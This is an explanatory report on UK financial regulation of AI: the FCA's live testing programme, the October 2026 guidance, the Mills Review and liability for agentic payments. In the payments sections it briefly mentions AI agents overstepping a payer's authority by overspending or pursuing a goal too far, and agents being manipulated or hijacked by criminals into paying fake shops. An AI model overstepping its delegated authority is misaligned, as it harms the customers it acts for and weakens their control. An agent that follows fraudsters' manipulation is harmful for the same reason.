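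The limit is much weaker for small groups of customers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, for drug trials, that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 conversations were with recently bereaved customers, the true rate of harm for them could be as high as 1 in 50.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm before treating a result of zero as reassuring. If the firm's reviewers notice only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. If the firm just waits for complaints, a result of zero may be very weak evidence of safety, because customers often don't know that an answer was wrong.

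### Language models whose answers vary

A traditional credit model normally gives the same score every time it receives the same application, but a language model may give different ones. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs for each combination of model, task and setting. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave consistent output in only 12.5% of runs, while two much smaller models were consistent in every run.

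The researchers conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but their evidence is limited. They tested only five models, and GPT-OSS-120B's true consistency could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes one of the two small models that scored 100%. Their main measure was whether outputs were identical, but two differently worded answers can both be right. It matters much more to a customer whether the facts and the recommendation stay the same.

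A model's answers to the same request can vary with how busy the system is. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model produced 80 different answers. The answers differed because the computer processed requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly changed the calculations. A live test would include busy periods, so it could reveal variation that a laboratory test with one user at a time could miss.

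Firms should ask each test question several times. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. With 16 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 19%.

If a supplier replaces its model halfway through a test of 3,000 conversations, the firm has tested two systems with 1,500 conversations each. With no harmful answers, the upper limit on the current version's rate of harmful answers is 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. A firm can ask its supplier to keep one version available throughout the test. It should also rerun a fixed set of questions regularly to detect changes the supplier doesn't announce.

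The Mills Review also addressed this in July 2026. The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that validating a model only at deployment is not enough because of continuous updates and outside inputs. Firms also need to track drift, declining performance and unusual results in live use.

### Agents whose errors add up

An AI agent may take many steps to finish a task, and a mistake in one step can spoil the steps that follow. If an agent completes each of ten steps correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the task correctly only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so nearly 300 of 3,000 tasks would go wrong.

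The real figure could be better or worse. A later step may catch an earlier mistake, as when an agent checks a payee's name before sending money. But if an agent misreads a company's name at the start of a Know Your Customer check, it may then collect accurate information about the wrong company. Each later step would look correct on its own, so the firm has to check the final result as well as the steps.

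For agentic payments, a firm could measure how often the money went to the right payee, in the right amount and with the customer's permission. It should also count the payments that its spending limits blocked. Customers lose nothing when a payment is blocked, but a rising number of blocked payments would be an early sign that the agent was making more mistakes or that criminals had found a way to manipulate it.

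An agent should get less freedom where its errors could do more harm. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the Mills Review, firms are likely to automate more of the tasks that are routine or "easy to reverse", and to apply stronger controls to valuable or important ones. A live test could also begin with less risky tasks. An agent might first prepare payments for customers to approve, then make small payments to existing payees, and only later pay new ones.

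### What live testing adds to laboratory tests

Laboratory tests are better than live tests for many purposes. A firm can ask a chatbot about bereavement 30,000 times, simulate a recession or attack a payment agent without harming anyone. It can also repeat a test exactly after fixing a fault, which is rarely possible with real customers.

A laboratory test can only include situations the firm has thought of. Respondents to the 2025 consultation told the FCA that live testing would show how models handle varied data, other software and real users. A customer might paste a whole bank statement into a chat window, or answer a question about income with "depends on the month". Employees who are supposed to check the model's decisions may be too busy to read them properly.

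Customers also change their behaviour in response to a model. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a data scientist at a bank describes how customers discovered that using their accounts more often raised their credit limits. The bank then added other factors that limited how much they could gain this way. Data from before the model existed could not have revealed this behaviour. A six-month test might, but only if customers adapt quickly enough.

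A live test will miss people who never enter its data. Someone who finds a chatbot confusing may give up before asking a question, and the firm may record only a short conversation with no complaint. The test also covers only the economic conditions of its six months, so a small number of respondents wanted the programme to simulate a crisis.

Some harms appear only when many firms use similar models. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 20% of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, all three will refuse about 80 of the same people (0.2³, or 0.8%). If the lenders use the same model and data, all three will refuse the same 2,000 people. Each lender would find a 20% error rate in its own test in either case, so none of them would notice the difference.

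Similar models could also make a recession worse. In its lending example, the FCA asks how to prevent this when lenders use models to estimate how much money to set aside for losses. If many models predict large losses at the first signs of trouble, lenders may all reduce lending at once. Businesses that needed a loan to survive would then fail, and some of the predicted losses would occur.

The FCA's revised terms list effects on the wider financial system, where relevant, among the topics for the discovery phase, but one firm's monitoring data cannot show how its rivals' models behave. With the firms' cooperation, the FCA could investigate this by sending the same set of fictional applicants to several lenders' models and counting how many applicants every lender refuses.

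## Parliament's criticism and the FCA's October 2026 guidance

AI Live Testing helps the firms that are accepted, but every other firm using AI has to interpret the same rules alone. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the FCA, asked the regulator to give all firms practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA responded in October with a set of examples.

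### What the Treasury Committee found

The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry in February 2025 and published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, on 20 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, the MPs concluded that the public and the financial system were "exposed to potential serious harm" because regulators were not doing enough. They described the regulators' approach as "wait-and-see".

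The Committee had heard that customers might never learn why an AI system refused them credit or insurance, and that chatbots outside the FCA's control could give people misleading financial advice. It was also concerned about fraud, cyber attacks and the industry's dependence on a few large technology companies.

Rusu told MPs that 132 firms had applied to the Supercharged Sandbox in 2025 and around 50 to AI Live Testing, and that she had doubled her team in four years to meet demand. The Committee still found that firms had "little practical clarity" about how current rules applied to AI, according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*.

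The application figures support both sides, because they suggest that firms value the FCA's help but also that many cannot work out the rules without it. The FCA admitted only seven firms to the first cohort, so most applicants got no live test. The programme was also a weak defence for the FCA, because the first cohort had started only three months before the Committee reported and the FCA had published no results.

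The Committee made three main recommendations, which the law firm HFW summarises in *AI in financial services* (2026):

- The FCA should publish guidance on how its rules apply to AI, and on senior managers' accountability when AI causes harm.
- The FCA and the PRA should run stress tests specific to AI.
- The Treasury should designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties.

A stress test examines how firms would cope with a severe but plausible shock. An AI stress test might simulate the failure, on the last Friday before Christmas, of a model that several banks use for fraud checks. Each bank would have to show how many payments its staff could check by hand and what it would do with the rest.

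HFW points out that the Committee cannot order a regulator to do any of this. But it can question the FCA's leaders in public and publish their answers, so ignoring a recommendation has political consequences.

### The FCA's reply

The Committee published the replies in a special report on 16 April 2026, five days before Rusu announced the second cohort. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label. The FCA argued that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already cover AI, and cited its supervision, sandboxes and live testing as evidence that it was active.

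The FCA also listed its contacts with industry over the previous 12 months. It had looked at how firms were using AI, what their data could support, and how accurate different generative models were, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

Computer Weekly quotes the FCA as saying that it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because of the nature of the technology. The FCA still agreed to share examples of good practice. This was less than the guidance the Committee had asked for, which can explain what a rule means for every firm rather than describe what one firm did.

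The FCA gives much the same reason for avoiding rules as Rathi did, that AI changes too fast for them. This argument is more persuasive for technical standards than for accountability. The FCA could have decided whether the head of operations or the head of risk is responsible for a lending model without waiting for the technology to stabilise, because the answer doesn't depend on which model the bank uses.

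Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, criticised the Treasury more than the regulators. She said that the Bank of England was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" of the Treasury over critical third parties. The replies came in the week that large UK banks were talking to regulators and security organisations about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found decades-old software vulnerabilities. Hillier cited the model as a reason for regulators to be proactive.

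### How the FCA collected its examples

In May 2026 the FCA reopened the AI Input Zone, its online survey, and gave firms until 19 June to respond. The FCA asked what helped them to deploy AI safely, what was stopping them and which topics it should cover, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026).

Henrike Mueller, who leads AI Live Testing, also worked on the publication. Mueller wrote in June that it had to draw on the latest industry practice and "answer the most urgent questions", according to the trade publication FOW (2026). At the time, the FCA was discussing with firms how they oversee AI systems, monitor outcomes, explain decisions and treat vulnerable customers fairly.

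The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected the publication to become the FCA's practical benchmark. Plenitude Consulting's *FCA outlines AI strategy shaped by industry engagement* (2026) listed governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability as the promised topics.

The FCA published *AI in financial services*, subtitled "good practice and areas for improvement", on 19 October. The FCA drew the examples from its supervision, its wider contact with industry and the AI Lab, including AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox.

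These sources provide different kinds of evidence. In a live test, the FCA and Advai see a firm's plans before launch and its results afterwards, so they can judge whether a safeguard worked. A supervisor may discover a failure that the firm would never have volunteered. A firm answering a survey will probably describe something that went well. Sandbox examples can show that an idea works technically, but not how real customers respond to it.

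AI Live Testing probably supplied only a small part of the evidence. Lawyers quoted by Law360 in October referred to failings at more than 200 companies, but only 14 firms have joined the programme. The first cohort had finished testing by 19 October, but the second was still testing, so any examples from it were provisional.

### The three areas of the guidance

The guidance focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which republishes a Latham & Watkins briefing. The guidance does not treat model testing and explainability, two of the promised topics, as separate areas, though a firm needs both to satisfy the Consumer Duty. The rest of this part uses invented examples, not the FCA's, to show what each area involves.

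#### The Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers

Suppose a lender uses AI to decide when to text borrowers who have missed a payment. The model learns that messages sent at 11pm bring in the most money. Repayments rise by 12%, and the lender considers the project a success. But some borrowers who pay at that hour are anxious and are paying with a second, more expensive loan.

Judging the system by repayments alone would be poor practice. The lender would do better to check whether those borrowers then miss other bills or take on new debt, and to compare the results for customers who have told the lender about a mental health problem. The lender could also ban messages after 8pm, whatever the model recommends.

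Many vulnerable customers never tell a firm about their circumstances. A widow might write to an insurer's chatbot, "My husband always dealt with this." A good system would recognise a possible bereavement and offer to connect her to trained staff. The insurer could test this by writing a few hundred messages that hint at bereavement, illness or money trouble, and counting how many the chatbot misses.

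In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone says safeguards are especially important where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. He also wants insurers to govern each use according to its risks, since a tool that helps to settle claims can cause kinds of harm that a back-office tool cannot.

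#### Governance and accountability

Governance often fails when a system's use changes. For example, a bank might approve a model that summarises complaints and name the head of operations as accountable for it. If the complaints team later starts using the summaries to decide which customers get compensation, the same software now affects people's money, and nobody has approved that use.

The bank could prevent this by keeping a register of its systems and their purposes, and requiring a new approval whenever a system's purpose changes. The FCA applies the same principle in AI Live Testing.

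A senior manager also needs information that could reveal a problem. A monthly report that the model is 96% accurate gives the head of operations little to question. If the report also included the ten worst errors, the number of customers affected and the cases where staff disagreed with the model, the manager could act on it and later use it to help show that they had taken reasonable steps.

#### Operational resilience

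In the guidance, the FCA warned about "overreliance" on AI providers, O'Hanlon reported. A backup can hide this problem. An insurer might use one company's chatbot to take claims and pay a second company for a replacement in case the first fails. If both companies rent the same underlying model, an outage of that model will stop both chatbots.

The outage could also come during a surge in claims. After a storm, the insurer might get 6,000 claims in a day instead of 1,000, while its staff can handle only 1,500 without the chatbot. A plan to "switch to the call centre" would then leave 4,500 customers waiting. The insurer would discover this in a rehearsal only if it simulated a storm day.

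Resilience also includes defence against attackers who use AI. On 15 May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on the most advanced AI models and cyber security. According to Cooley, they said firms should be able to prevent, detect, contain and respond to attacks. Like the October guidance, the statement created no new requirements.

### What a firm risks by ignoring the examples

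The FCA had promised not to introduce new rules on AI, so a firm doesn't break a rule just by departing from an example. It has taken the same position on similar publications. Its examples of good practice on products and services under the Consumer Duty "do not introduce new regulatory requirements", according to a list of regulatory publications from the trade association NPA.

The legal risk comes from the rules the examples illustrate. If the lender's late-night texts push borrowers deeper into debt, the FCA could take action under the Consumer Duty. A defence that nobody could have foreseen the problem would be much weaker if the FCA had already published an example of it. The FCA can use such material to help show what a firm should have anticipated and how serious the breach was.

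Customers could also cite the examples in complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, even though the examples are not binding. When the service decides what is fair, it considers regulators' guidance and good industry practice as well as the rules.

A firm can still choose another method. Instead of building a monitoring system, a small broker with 300 customers might telephone each one who has used its AI tool. If the calls reveal problems as reliably as the system would, the broker has a good justification to give the FCA. It should write down its reasons when it chooses this method, because they will be much less convincing if it first gives them after something has gone wrong.

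Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the good and poor examples and to prepare evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. This is sensible for any use that affects customers, but a firm could waste a lot of time doing it for minor tools, such as one that books meeting rooms.

### How far the FCA met the Committee's request

The table compares the Committee's recommendations with what the authorities had done by early December 2026.

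| Recommendation | What the authorities did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance on applying existing rules to AI by the end of 2026 | The FCA published examples on 19 October | On time, but examples leave gaps |
| Guidance on senior managers' accountability for harm from AI | The FCA made governance and accountability one of the three areas | Partly met, and lawyers still see a gap |
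| AI-specific stress tests | The Bank of England announced simulations of AI agents that trade | Useful research, but not a stress test of firms |
| Designation of major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026 | The Treasury made the first designations in July | Under way before the deadline |

The Committee wanted the guidance to be "comprehensive", which is hard to achieve with examples. If one example describes a lender that checks its model every week and another describes a lender that never checks, a lender that checks every three months cannot tell from them whether it complies.

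However, a precise rule for monitoring could be worse. Weekly checks would be excessive for a lender that makes ten loans a month and far too slow for a company that processes thousands of payments a minute. Examples with clear reasons are probably more useful than a fixed interval. This argument doesn't apply to accountability, where the FCA could name a default senior manager and let firms depart from that default if they explain why.

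Accountability also drew the sharpest criticism. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote a month after publication that the FCA's findings did little to clarify what it expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, 2026). This matters because the Committee had asked specifically about senior managers, and the Mills Review had left their regime unchanged in July.

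Bradley was more positive and called the findings a timely reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass". The two reactions, neither of which came from a consumer representative, are compatible because a firm can accept that the rules apply and still not know what they require.

The Bank of England's plan addresses only part of the Committee's concern about stress tests. The Bank is working with authorities abroad to simulate trading agents and find out when they might herd, meaning all buy or sell together. For example, if 20 funds' agents each sell when a bond's price falls 3%, their sales could push the price down another 5% and set off further selling. A simulation can show when this might happen, but not whether a particular bank could survive the sell-off, or whether it could keep serving customers if its AI supplier failed.

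### Closer supervision

Rusu gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series on the day the guidance came out, alongside a wider set of announcements. The FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It wants to use AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms are doing and step in sooner when it finds a possible problem.

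This makes the examples more important. An FCA supervisor can read only a small sample of a bank's complaints, but software could process all of them and detect that 40 customers in a month had described the same chatbot error. Latham & Watkins expects scrutiny of firms' AI to increase.

The FCA will face the same problems it describes to firms. If its software wrongly flags a small broker, the broker may spend weeks answering questions, and if it misses a pattern, customers may go unprotected. The FCA would need to measure both kinds of error and keep a named person responsible for decisions, as it expects banks to do.

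EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA also urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer. This responds to one of the Committee's concerns, but the FCA could not require them to do so. Someone who asks a general chatbot whether to cash in a pension may not be dealing with a regulated firm, and so may have none of the protections that Scottish Widows' customers have.

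In its April reply, the FCA had welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act and promised to work with Ofcom, which enforces it. The Act mainly targets illegal and harmful content, so it was probably not designed to stop a chatbot from giving well-written but unsuitable answers about pensions.

### The November platform

On 19 November the FCA launched an online platform that collects real examples of how financial firms are using AI. The FCA (2026) called the platform a world first and said it will help firms identify emerging trends and opportunities. Five days later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a separate page of expectations for AI agents.

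The platform partly meets the requests for shared learning that firms and others made in 2025. A building society considering an AI complaints tool could see whether others already use one, which might persuade a cautious risk committee to consider it. But even if ten firms use a tool, that doesn't show that it works, because they may have copied one another.

In its announcement, the FCA emphasised adoption and opportunity, and didn't present the platform as the incident repository that some respondents had wanted. The building society would benefit at least as much from learning why another firm had withdrawn a similar tool.

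## Rules for AI agents in finance, July to November 2026

UK payment rules assume that a person decides to make each payment, but an AI agent may choose the seller, price and payment time while its owner is asleep. GoCardless is testing agentic payments in the second cohort. Meanwhile, the government, the FCA and three other regulators have started to set out how the rules might apply to AI agents.

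### How an AI agent buys a washing machine

Suppose a customer's washing machine breaks. They tell an AI agent to buy a new one for no more than £400, and then they go to work.

The *Payment Services Regulations 2017* require the payer's consent before a payment counts as authorised, and that consent can cover one payment or a whole series. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from the security think tank RUSI, explains that people can give this consent in advance instead of approving every payment. The law therefore allows a standing permission, but what it covers is often unclear. The customer told the agent about the £400 limit, but may have agreed with the bank only that a fingerprint on their phone counts as consent.

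The next step is authentication. When a customer starts an electronic payment, the payment company must normally check two of the three factors Freshfields (2026) lists: knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). An AI agent has no fingerprint, and giving it the customer's password and security codes defeats the purpose of the check. The bank could ask the customer to approve the purchase on their phone, but the agent would have to wait until the customer responds, and the offer may have ended by then.

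A customer can also authenticate once and set limits for later payments, as with variable recurring payments. This suits payments to an energy company the customer already knows, but it is much riskier when the agent can pay any shop it finds.

The shop and the bank also need to know whose agent they are dealing with. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, points out that the UK has no register of companies that operate AI agents. A firm that receives an agent's request may be unable to tell it from an impostor's. Payment and technology companies are developing their own ways to verify agents, but these don't work together.

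Addleshaw Goddard says that a payment initiation company, which starts payments from a customer's bank account, remains responsible for what its AI agent does. But the law firm thinks it is unclear who has "initiated" a payment when the agent acts on its own.

### Who bears the loss

The table shows how current rules would probably treat four ways in which the purchase could go wrong.

| What happens | Likely result |
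|---|---|
| The agent buys a machine that is too wide for the kitchen | The customer authorised the payment and has to return the machine to the shop |
| The agent spends £520 | The bank owes a refund if the £400 limit was part of the consent it agreed with the customer, but the result is unclear if only the agent knew the limit |
| A criminal takes control of the agent and sends money to their own account | The bank refunds the customer, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
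| The agent pays a fake shop by bank transfer | The customer may not qualify for either of the two main kinds of refund |

The first result follows from the ordinary rule that customers are bound by payments they authenticate, even if an AI system chose the goods (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). In the third case, the bank might argue that the customer was negligent in giving the agent their password. Customers must take reasonable steps to protect their security details, and it is unclear whether sharing them with a well-known AI product breaks that duty.

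Fake shops are a realistic danger for AI agents that make purchases. The shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and fraudsters set up copies of its website. In June, a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of these fake sites in its answers to shoppers, according to RUSI. Those shoppers could still look at the site before paying, but an agent with permission to pay might complete the purchase before the shopper had seen it.

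The first kind of refund is for unauthorised payments, but the bank can argue that the customer authorised this one by telling the agent to buy a machine. The second, which began in October 2024, is for people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. It applies only when fraudsters "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. A customer who paid by card might do better, because card networks have their own refund procedures.

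Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the main problem is deciding when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority, whether because the model generated false information or because it went too far in pursuing its goal. Such a dispute would depend heavily on records of what the customer asked for and what the agent did.

Retailers also disagree about who should be liable. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* reports a survey about a disputed £2,000 purchase by an AI agent. 24% of respondents said liability would depend on the circumstances, 21% wanted to share it and 18% would hold the AI company responsible.

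There is a good case for refunding consumers first and letting the companies argue about the cost afterwards, because a customer cannot inspect the agent's software or prove why it trusted a fake shop. Refunds for tricked transfers already work roughly this way, with the sending and receiving payment companies sharing the cost. But a bank would be paying for the mistakes of an agent it neither chose nor controls, so it might refuse all payments made by agents. Making AI companies pay a share would reduce this problem and give them a reason to make their agents harder to fool.

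In July 2026 the government asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agentic payments, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. The government wants industry to lead on new standards but is open to legislation, Pinsent Masons reports.

### What the Mills Review recommended

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The January 2026 consultation, which included the FCA's *Future evolution of AI technology*, covered the technology and its effects on firms, consumers and regulators. Mills received 140 written responses and published the results on 6 July, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

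Mills concluded that the existing rules are sound but will come under strain as AI acts more independently. The Review makes seven recommendations, which the FCA is free to reject.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Review which activities the FCA regulates | Study how people use general chatbots for financial decisions, and whether the FCA needs more powers |
| Coordinate with other authorities | Plan for AI failures that affect many firms or countries |
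| Monitor the move to autonomous AI | Explain how existing rules apply as people hand over more decisions |
| Expand the AI Lab | Assess new AI models before they become part of firms' main operations |
| Lay the foundations for agentic finance | Set standards for agents' identity, permissions and accountability |
| Use AI in supervision | Look for problems across firms, with people making the important decisions |
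| Develop a public-interest AI service | Explore free, trustworthy help with money for everyone |

Mills prefers to develop the standards for agentic finance through open finance, which would let customers share data from savings, pensions and insurance as they already can from bank accounts. The advantage is that open finance covers more than payments. The Review acknowledges that it may develop more slowly than AI, so companies could launch agents before the standards exist.

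The FCA has since announced plans that closely match two of the recommendations. In October it said it would develop a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The same day, it announced a plan to become an "agentic regulator", and this plan resembles the recommendation on supervision.

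### Accountability when AI acts by itself

The Review describes five levels of AI autonomy, which differ in what the person does. At the first two, a person uses AI as a tool or works alongside it. At the third, AI might recommend moving £5,000 to a better savings account and leave the decision to the person. At the fourth, it prepares the transfer for approval. At the fifth, it moves the money within agreed limits while the person monitors the results.

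Mills finds that the senior managers rules and the Consumer Duty work well at the first three levels. Oversight becomes harder at the fourth, and at the fifth a named manager is still accountable but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The Consumer Duty has a similar problem, because a customer who agreed once to let an agent manage their savings may not understand the thousands of small decisions that follow.

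The levels are a useful way to think about the rules, but they describe how a firm designed its system, not how carefully people use it. If an employee approves 300 payments an hour, the system is still classed at the fourth level, but it may in effect be deciding alone. Supervisors should therefore check how long people spend on each approval.

The Review recommends that the FCA clarify what "reasonable steps" senior managers must take, but does not define them. Lawyers were still complaining about the lack of clarity after the October guidance.

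### Which AI companies the FCA regulates

A company needs the FCA's permission to carry on certain activities as a business. The Treasury sets the list of these activities, which includes personal financial advice but usually not general guidance.

AI chatbots make this boundary hard to apply. Someone might ask a general chatbot what a pension is, then upload their statements, then ask which fund to choose. The conversation may have moved from information to something very like advice, although the company did not intend to offer a financial service. In the Review's research, about 26% of people trusted general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice, and few knew that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

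Regulated firms told the Review that they cannot offer such personal help as freely as unregulated AI companies can. This is a fair complaint about competition, but relaxing the rules for banks wouldn't protect the chatbot's users. Fully regulating every chatbot that discusses money would be excessive and might lead companies to block useful questions about budgeting or debt.

The Mills Review says the FCA should consider reviewing general-purpose AI models within three to six months, which means by 6 January 2027 at the latest. A&O Shearman wrote that the FCA "will" do this, which overstates the recommendation.

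Mills also suggests using the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury apply rules to an activity without requiring full authorisation. The government could, for example, make AI companies disclose when a bank has paid to appear first in a chatbot's recommendations. Such a rule seems more proportionate than treating the whole company as a financial adviser.

### When many firms depend on the same AI

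Financial firms told the Review that they rely on a few models, mostly American, and a few large cloud companies. One supplier's failure could therefore disrupt many firms at once, and firms using similar models could all withdraw from the same group of customers.

A gradual fault can be harder to find than an outage. Suppose 50 payment companies rent the same fraud model, and an update raises the share of honest payments it blocks from 2.0% to 2.3%. If each company handles 1,000 honest payments a day, each would block about 23 instead of 20, which could easily be chance. The total across all 50 would rise from about 1,000 to 1,150, which would almost never happen by chance, so someone who can see the combined figures could find the fault in a day.

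In *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) summarise the Mills Review as concluding that supervision "cannot remain firm-by-firm". The Review proposes keeping the supervision of individual firms and adding monitoring across the market.

The monitoring would need frequent data in a common format, and providing it costs small firms proportionately more. The Review suggests longer transition periods and simpler systems for these firms. It also proposes a joint plan for AI incidents, so that regulators would know who should contact the supplier and warn other firms.

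The Treasury can already designate suppliers as critical third parties, but only if their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier of a model that gives slightly worse advice to a million savers might not qualify. The Review therefore suggests that the FCA ask for broader powers.

### Support and criticism

The Review's decision not to propose new AI rules matches what much of the industry had asked for. In November 2025, before the Review began, the banking trade body UK Finance (2025) warned against regulating agentic AI "prematurely". TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission on behalf of banks, insurers and investment firms, asked for "targeted clarity" on existing rules. According to the Review, no firm wanted to change the model for holding senior managers accountable.

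The firms' support isn't surprising, since they would have to comply with any new rules. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups told the Review that people were already making poor financial decisions because of wrong or incomplete information from AI. Waiting for better evidence could allow this harm to continue.

There is also pressure for new payments rules. Pinsent Masons expects agentic transactions to need new rules on consent and authorisation. According to Retail Gazette, the chief executive of the Payments Association said businesses were already processing payments started by AI without enough control or clarity about liability. Fraud systems built to recognise human behaviour were also blocking or flagging legitimate agents.

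The UK could therefore change its payment law while keeping its general approach to AI. The Consumer Duty requires a bank to avoid foreseeable harm, but it does not set out how the bank, the AI company and the customer should divide a £400 loss.

### What the FCA expects of firms and technology companies

The FCA works with the competition, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November they set out what they expect of companies launching such agents in a letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026).

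The regulators complained in the letter that companies' engagement had "not been consistently early or open". In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) welcomed the letter but criticised the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on people's behalf.

The FCA published its own page, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, on 24 November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplies it. They must understand how independently it acts, what risks it creates and how to control it, including under stress.

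Firms also have to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. A bank, for example, should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on.

Technology companies and social media platforms have to look at what their agents do, because the FCA says that calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt a company from authorisation. For example, if an agent in a messaging app introduces users to a lender for a commission, the company may be acting as a credit broker. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) also mentions agents that arrange borrowing, help make payments or take investment decisions.

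AI companies should give clear and consistent warnings about the limits of their financial information and build supporting safeguards into their products. The safeguards are important because a warning is easy to ignore. Someone who gets a detailed plan for their pension may follow it even if the last line says it isn't financial advice. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wanted agents to have clear limits and had outlined good and poor practice.

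The FCA accepts that it can be hard to tell when a language model that uses personal information needs authorisation, and the FCA cannot itself change which activities require it. If each bank decides whether to accept agents, a customer's agent may work with one account and not another. The expectations Albu describes don't cover who pays when an agent is deceived. The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, where firms, technology companies and policymakers can work on these issues.

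### What live tests could add

A live test of agentic payments could show which problems are common. In an invented example, customers dispute 40 of 5,000 purchases. The agent bought the wrong thing from a genuine seller in 25 cases, misunderstood a spending limit in 12, and paid a fraudster in three. Easy returns and clearer permissions would then probably help more customers than a new fraud refund, although the three frauds might account for most of the money lost.

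A firm could also compare different kinds of permission, as far as the authentication rules allow. It might ask some customers to approve each purchase and let others set a monthly budget, then count the mistakes and abandoned purchases in each group. When a payment went wrong, the firm and the FCA could check whether they could tell from the records what the customer had authorised.

The results would not show who ought to bear a loss, which is partly a question of fairness. They would also come only from firms admitted to the programme. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that smaller firms and new entrants find it harder to use sandboxes and similar services, so their problems may receive less attention.

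The FCA has linked its testing work to the Mills Review only in general terms. In its response to the Review, the FCA said that the recommendations build on its existing work, "not least allowing firms to test their use of AI with us", but it did not mention a particular test or finding. The second cohort's work on agentic payments can have contributed little, if anything, to the Review, because the cohort had started only about ten weeks before the Review came out and firms have to complete two preparatory phases before they go live.

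The November expectations came seven months after the cohort started, and by then there could have been more to report. Albu mentions the AI Lab as a place where firms can get help developing and testing agents, but not as a source of evidence for the expectations.

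## Evidence from earlier sandboxes and the evaluation due in early 2027

By early December 2026, the first cohort had finished testing and the second had a few weeks left. No firm had publicly withdrawn. The FCA had not announced any test results or a third cohort, or said whether it would make the programme permanent.

The FCA planned for only two cohorts in its revised terms, so the lack of a third is not a sign of trouble. In the same terms, it said the programme could become permanent, depending on "industry feedback and overall evaluation". It did not mention customer feedback, though the evaluation could include it.

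Mills recommended expanding the AI Lab. If the FCA does so before the evaluation is published, it will not know how well one of the Lab's main services worked. It could avoid this problem by expanding other parts of the Lab first, such as the Supercharged Sandbox.

In its April 2025 proposal, the FCA promised periodic updates and said it would publish interim findings where appropriate. It partly kept that promise with the October 2026 examples, but these also draw on its supervision and other work, so they are not a progress report on the programme.

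### Why the evaluation moved to 2027

The original evaluation date of spring 2026 was never realistic. The pilot was due to start in summer 2025 and run for about 12 months, so the report would have come out before testing ended.

In January 2026 the FCA moved the report to the end of the year because tests can take months, but this still left almost no time to analyse the last results. In April it moved the report again, to the first quarter of 2027, without giving a reason. The new date allows up to three months between the last test and the report.

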